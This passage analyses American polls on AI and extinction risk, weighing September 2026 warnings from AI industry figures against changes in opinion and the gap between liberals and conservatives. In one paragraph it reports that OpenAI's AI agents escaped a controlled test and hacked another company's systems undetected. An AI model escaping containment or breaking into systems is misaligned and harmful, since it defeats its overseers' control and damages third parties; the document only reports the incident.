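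They did test which messages people find motivating. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Because people had to choose, they couldn't rate everything as important, a common problem with ordinary rating scales.

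Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth of the six themes.

This ranking fits all the explanations to some extent, since a message should do badly if people don't care about it, don't really believe it or don't want to think about it. Fear of death looks like the weakest explanation, however. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also evoke mass death, but they did better than messages about extinction. The theme of children did well even though people in focus groups connected it with the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They argue that it did so because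 viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This argument is about distance and works just as well without terror management theory.

Other surveys support the idea that people see AI as something that happens to society and not to them. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. In an October 2025 survey (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), 48.6% of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. In a discussion of *The Argument*'s poll, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs also thought that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI's impact in their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing,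 where exposure to AI is already greatest.

A voter who expects extinction in 200 years, after their own death, can sincerely call it likely and still put the cost of living first. A voter who only weakly believes in the risk would give much the same answers. To tell the two apart, a pollster would have to ask about extinction within 10 or 20 years and about political priorities in the same survey, then check whether people who expect extinction soon are more likely to name AI as a priority.

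Trippenbach and colleagues want a public movement for AI regulation, and they argue that campaigners should lead with jobs, children and relationships instead of extinction. Rules won on those grounds, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that such a campaign might get no further than parental controls for chatbots. Their data supports the choice of opening theme better than the wider strategy. The survey ranked messages against each other but did not record whether anyone acted, so it can't show how many people any of the messages would move. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

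Jain expects opinion to change quickly if the harm becomes visible. He compared AI to abortion in the United States, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it.

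## The warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

The September 2026 warnings came mostly from people who build AI. In the second week of the month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years at more than 10% (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). Around 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, published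 in Fortune, 2026).

Pollsters responded to the warnings within days. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September, soon after Amodei's essay appeared. Ipsos polled for Reuters from 17 to 20 September, and YouGov for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. CBS News published a poll on 18 September and Quinnipiac University on 30 September. Because all these results came out after the warnings, they can show a change in opinion only where the pollster had asked the same question before.

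### Risk and concern in September

Public First asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The margin of error was 2.2 points. Landymore reported that another 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. The remaining respondents, about 15%, gave some other answer or none.

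Most news reports added up the top three answers to get 63%, or "about two-thirds". But "moderate", like "somewhat concerned", has no fixed meaning. Without the moderate answers, the total is 37%. That is between the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely in *The Argument*'s poll and the 53% of adults who thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. The three questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

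The 17% who answered "almost certain" are harder to explain. Few of them can simply have been repeating what they had heard from Anthropic's staff, because "almost certain" goes far beyond Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which was alarming enough to make the news. The question had no time limit, so some may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may have chosen the top of the scale to express how much they dislike AI.

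In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac's 38% is more than double the 18% who were very concerned in YouGov's April 2026 question about extinction. Part of the apparent increase comes from people who gave no opinion, who made up about 17% of YouGov's sample but only 2% of Quinnipiac's. Leaving them out of YouGov's results raises the share who were very concerned to 22% and the total who were concerned to 54%, still well below Quinnipiac's 38% and 73%.

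Wording could account for much of the remaining difference. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", whereas Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, and it's easy to be concerned about a potential threat. Questions about whether AI could threaten humanity had produced similar totals long before September 2026, with 76% among American voters in AIPI's July 2023 poll and 75% among Britons in December 2025. Those two polls differ from Quinnipiac's in other ways, but they make it hard to attribute its 73% to the warnings.

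Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans using AI worried 52% more, and AI agents 33%. The question didn't measure how much more one danger worried people than the other, so it can't establish that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse, as Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded. Misuse could also end in extinction, for example through an engineered disease. Still, only a third of people put autonomous agents first, even after the resignation and the slowdown call had drawn attention to AI escaping human control.

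In the CBS News poll, too, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to "harm people", a phrase that also covers disasters far smaller than extinction. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, the public was optimistic about scientific advances from AI but feared for jobs, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

### Comparing answers before and after the warnings

The closest before-and-after comparison comes from Reuters and Ipsos, which had been asking since March whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. 36% said negative in August and 39% in the poll of 17–20 September, the highest figure so far.

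The September sample was 1,277 people. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the difference was about 3.8 points, so the three-point rise could easily be chance, even before allowing for weighting. A record is also easier to set in a series that is only six months old. The small change is more informative because 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Yet half were unsure about AI's impact or didn't answer, while 39% called it negative and only 11% called it positive.

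Quinnipiac found even less change over a longer period. In its September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac described these results as little changed since March. Like the Reuters/Ipsos question, this one is about AI as a whole.

YouGov reported more of a shift. It headlined its report on the 18–21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Britain, after what it called a series of warnings that week, it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Both headlines are about AI's risks or impact in general, and they seem hard to reconcile with the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac results. The polls may be measuring different things. Someone who already thought in March that AI would do more harm than good could give the same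 answer in September, even if they had come to see the risks as more serious.

Polls on the speed of AI development allow a rougher comparison that extends into October. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, published a poll on 8 October, less than four weeks after Amodei's essay. In it, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Before the warnings, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gave a figure of 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% thought AI was moving too fast.

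The two polls show no sign of a rise, and comparing them directly may even make the later figure look too high. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, leaving almost no room for people without a view. Among those who gave a view, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in Pew's February survey (63 out of 84) and 65% in AP-NORC's October poll (64 out of 99). When undecided people have to answer, many are likely to settle for "about right", so the lower share probably doesn't mean that people had become calmer. The share saying "too slow" was also only 2% in Pew's survey, so the two polls probably differ in ways that have nothing to do with the warnings.

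These results resemble those of 2023, when daily worry rose by only four points between the April and June polls. The September 2026 warnings may have made people somewhat more negative about AI, but the repeated questions rule out a large, sudden change in overall opinion of AI. Those questions didn't mention extinction, so they can't show whether fear of it rose. The AP-NORC poll can't show whether such fear lasted, because it came out so soon after the warnings and its question was about speed. The best test would be to repeat YouGov's extinction question in late autumn and compare the result with April's 45%.

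### The gap between liberals and conservatives

National totals can hide large changes within one group. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, when YouGov published *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61% and 44%.

The 19-point rise among liberals is too big to be chance. Even with only 300 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points, allowing for weighting like that in YouGov's March 2025 poll. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, their rise alone would add almost five points to the national figure.

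Other polls point the same way, though they asked different things:

| Poll | Answer | Liberals, Democrats or Democratic voters | Conservatives, Republicans or Republican voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could put humankind's future at risk | 60% | 70% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% |
| YouGov, published March 2026 | Concerned about "a technology" ending the human race | 46% | 37% |
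| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| YouGov, published September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

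The ten-point gap between the two parties' voters in May 2023 had reversed by September 2026.

The September warnings can't have created this gap, since it was already visible in March, but they may have widened it. In early June, Democrats and Republicans were only five points apart on whether AI was advancing too quickly. By October they were about 25 points apart, mostly because the Republican figure was lower. Trump had come out against a slowdown in between, and it would be unsurprising if some of his supporters followed him. But the June and October polls again came from different pollsters and offered different answer options.

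Some evidence suggests that the warnings appeal more to liberals than to conservatives. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round of research, done before September, in which the firm argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The same three men called for a slowdown a few weeks later.

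But party loyalty only partly explains the results. More than half of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, and according to Landymore the 17% who thought destruction almost certain were evenly split between the two camps. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared how Democrats and Republicans rated Harris and Trump on several issues and found the smallest gap on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. The parties seem to have begun to separate on AI, but most people's concern doesn't yet seem to depend on their vote.

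### Other reasons for concern to rise

Any rise in September could also have come from a real incident. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and at first neither company knew. New reports about the incident appeared on 16 September, between the Politico and Reuters/Ipsos polls. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could refer to the incident as well as the resignation and the essay. An actual break-in is arguably more persuasive than a forecast, but no poll taken after both can separate their effects.

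Attitudes towards AI had also been getting worse for months. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' views had changed the most. If opinion was already shifting by about a point a month, some of the three-point change between August and September would have happened even without the warnings.

The campaign for the 3 November midterm elections may also have raised concern. Data centres had become an issue in major races, and local opponents objected to their noise and other effects. Candidates who attack data centres give voters a reason to dislike AI, and voters who dislike AI will probably also give more pessimistic answers to a question about human survival. Politics may also help explain the steep rise in concern among liberals since 2023. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling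 of AI, so some of his opponents may partly be expressing their opinion of the president when they say they are concerned about AI. This is speculation, but it would explain why concern rose among liberals and stayed level among conservatives.

### Headlines, policies and use

Public First asked people how large the risk was, not how afraid they were, but two headlines presented the same Politico figures as a measure of fear. Landymore's described most Americans as "terrified", and Common Dreams' was *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

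Questions about feelings give lower figures for strong emotion. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that in June, before the warnings, 21% of adults strongly agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI and another 39% somewhat agreed. A majority therefore reported some anxiety, but about two-thirds of that group agreed only somewhat. Quinnipiac's 38% "very concerned" is the strongest sign of intense worry in September, even allowing for its wording.

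People favored restrictions on AI, but mostly ones that stopped short of a halt. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. Harris voters were more likely to back the pause than Trump voters (58% to 44%). The phrase "good enough" may have attracted people who aren't frightened but see no need for better chatbots.

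Quinnipiac offered four options, including a middle course, and far fewer people chose the strictest. In its poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. People also put safe and responsible development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries, by 73% to 23%. Independent safety standards for AI companies, an even milder proposal, were the most popular. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported them even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them.

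In Engagious' research, people backed six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so this support is not a measure of fear. Distrust is reason enough to back such policies, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of those in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and only 26% considered it marketing. These findings are consistent, because a person can believe that executives sincerely fear their own product and still not trust them to handle it.

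In October about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was heading.

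People had also kept using AI as they grew warier of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported in March that AI use was increasing while opinions of it worsened. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on 5,154 adults surveyed in July, found a similar combination. Both surveys came before the September warnings, so they can't show whether the warnings led anyone to stop using AI.
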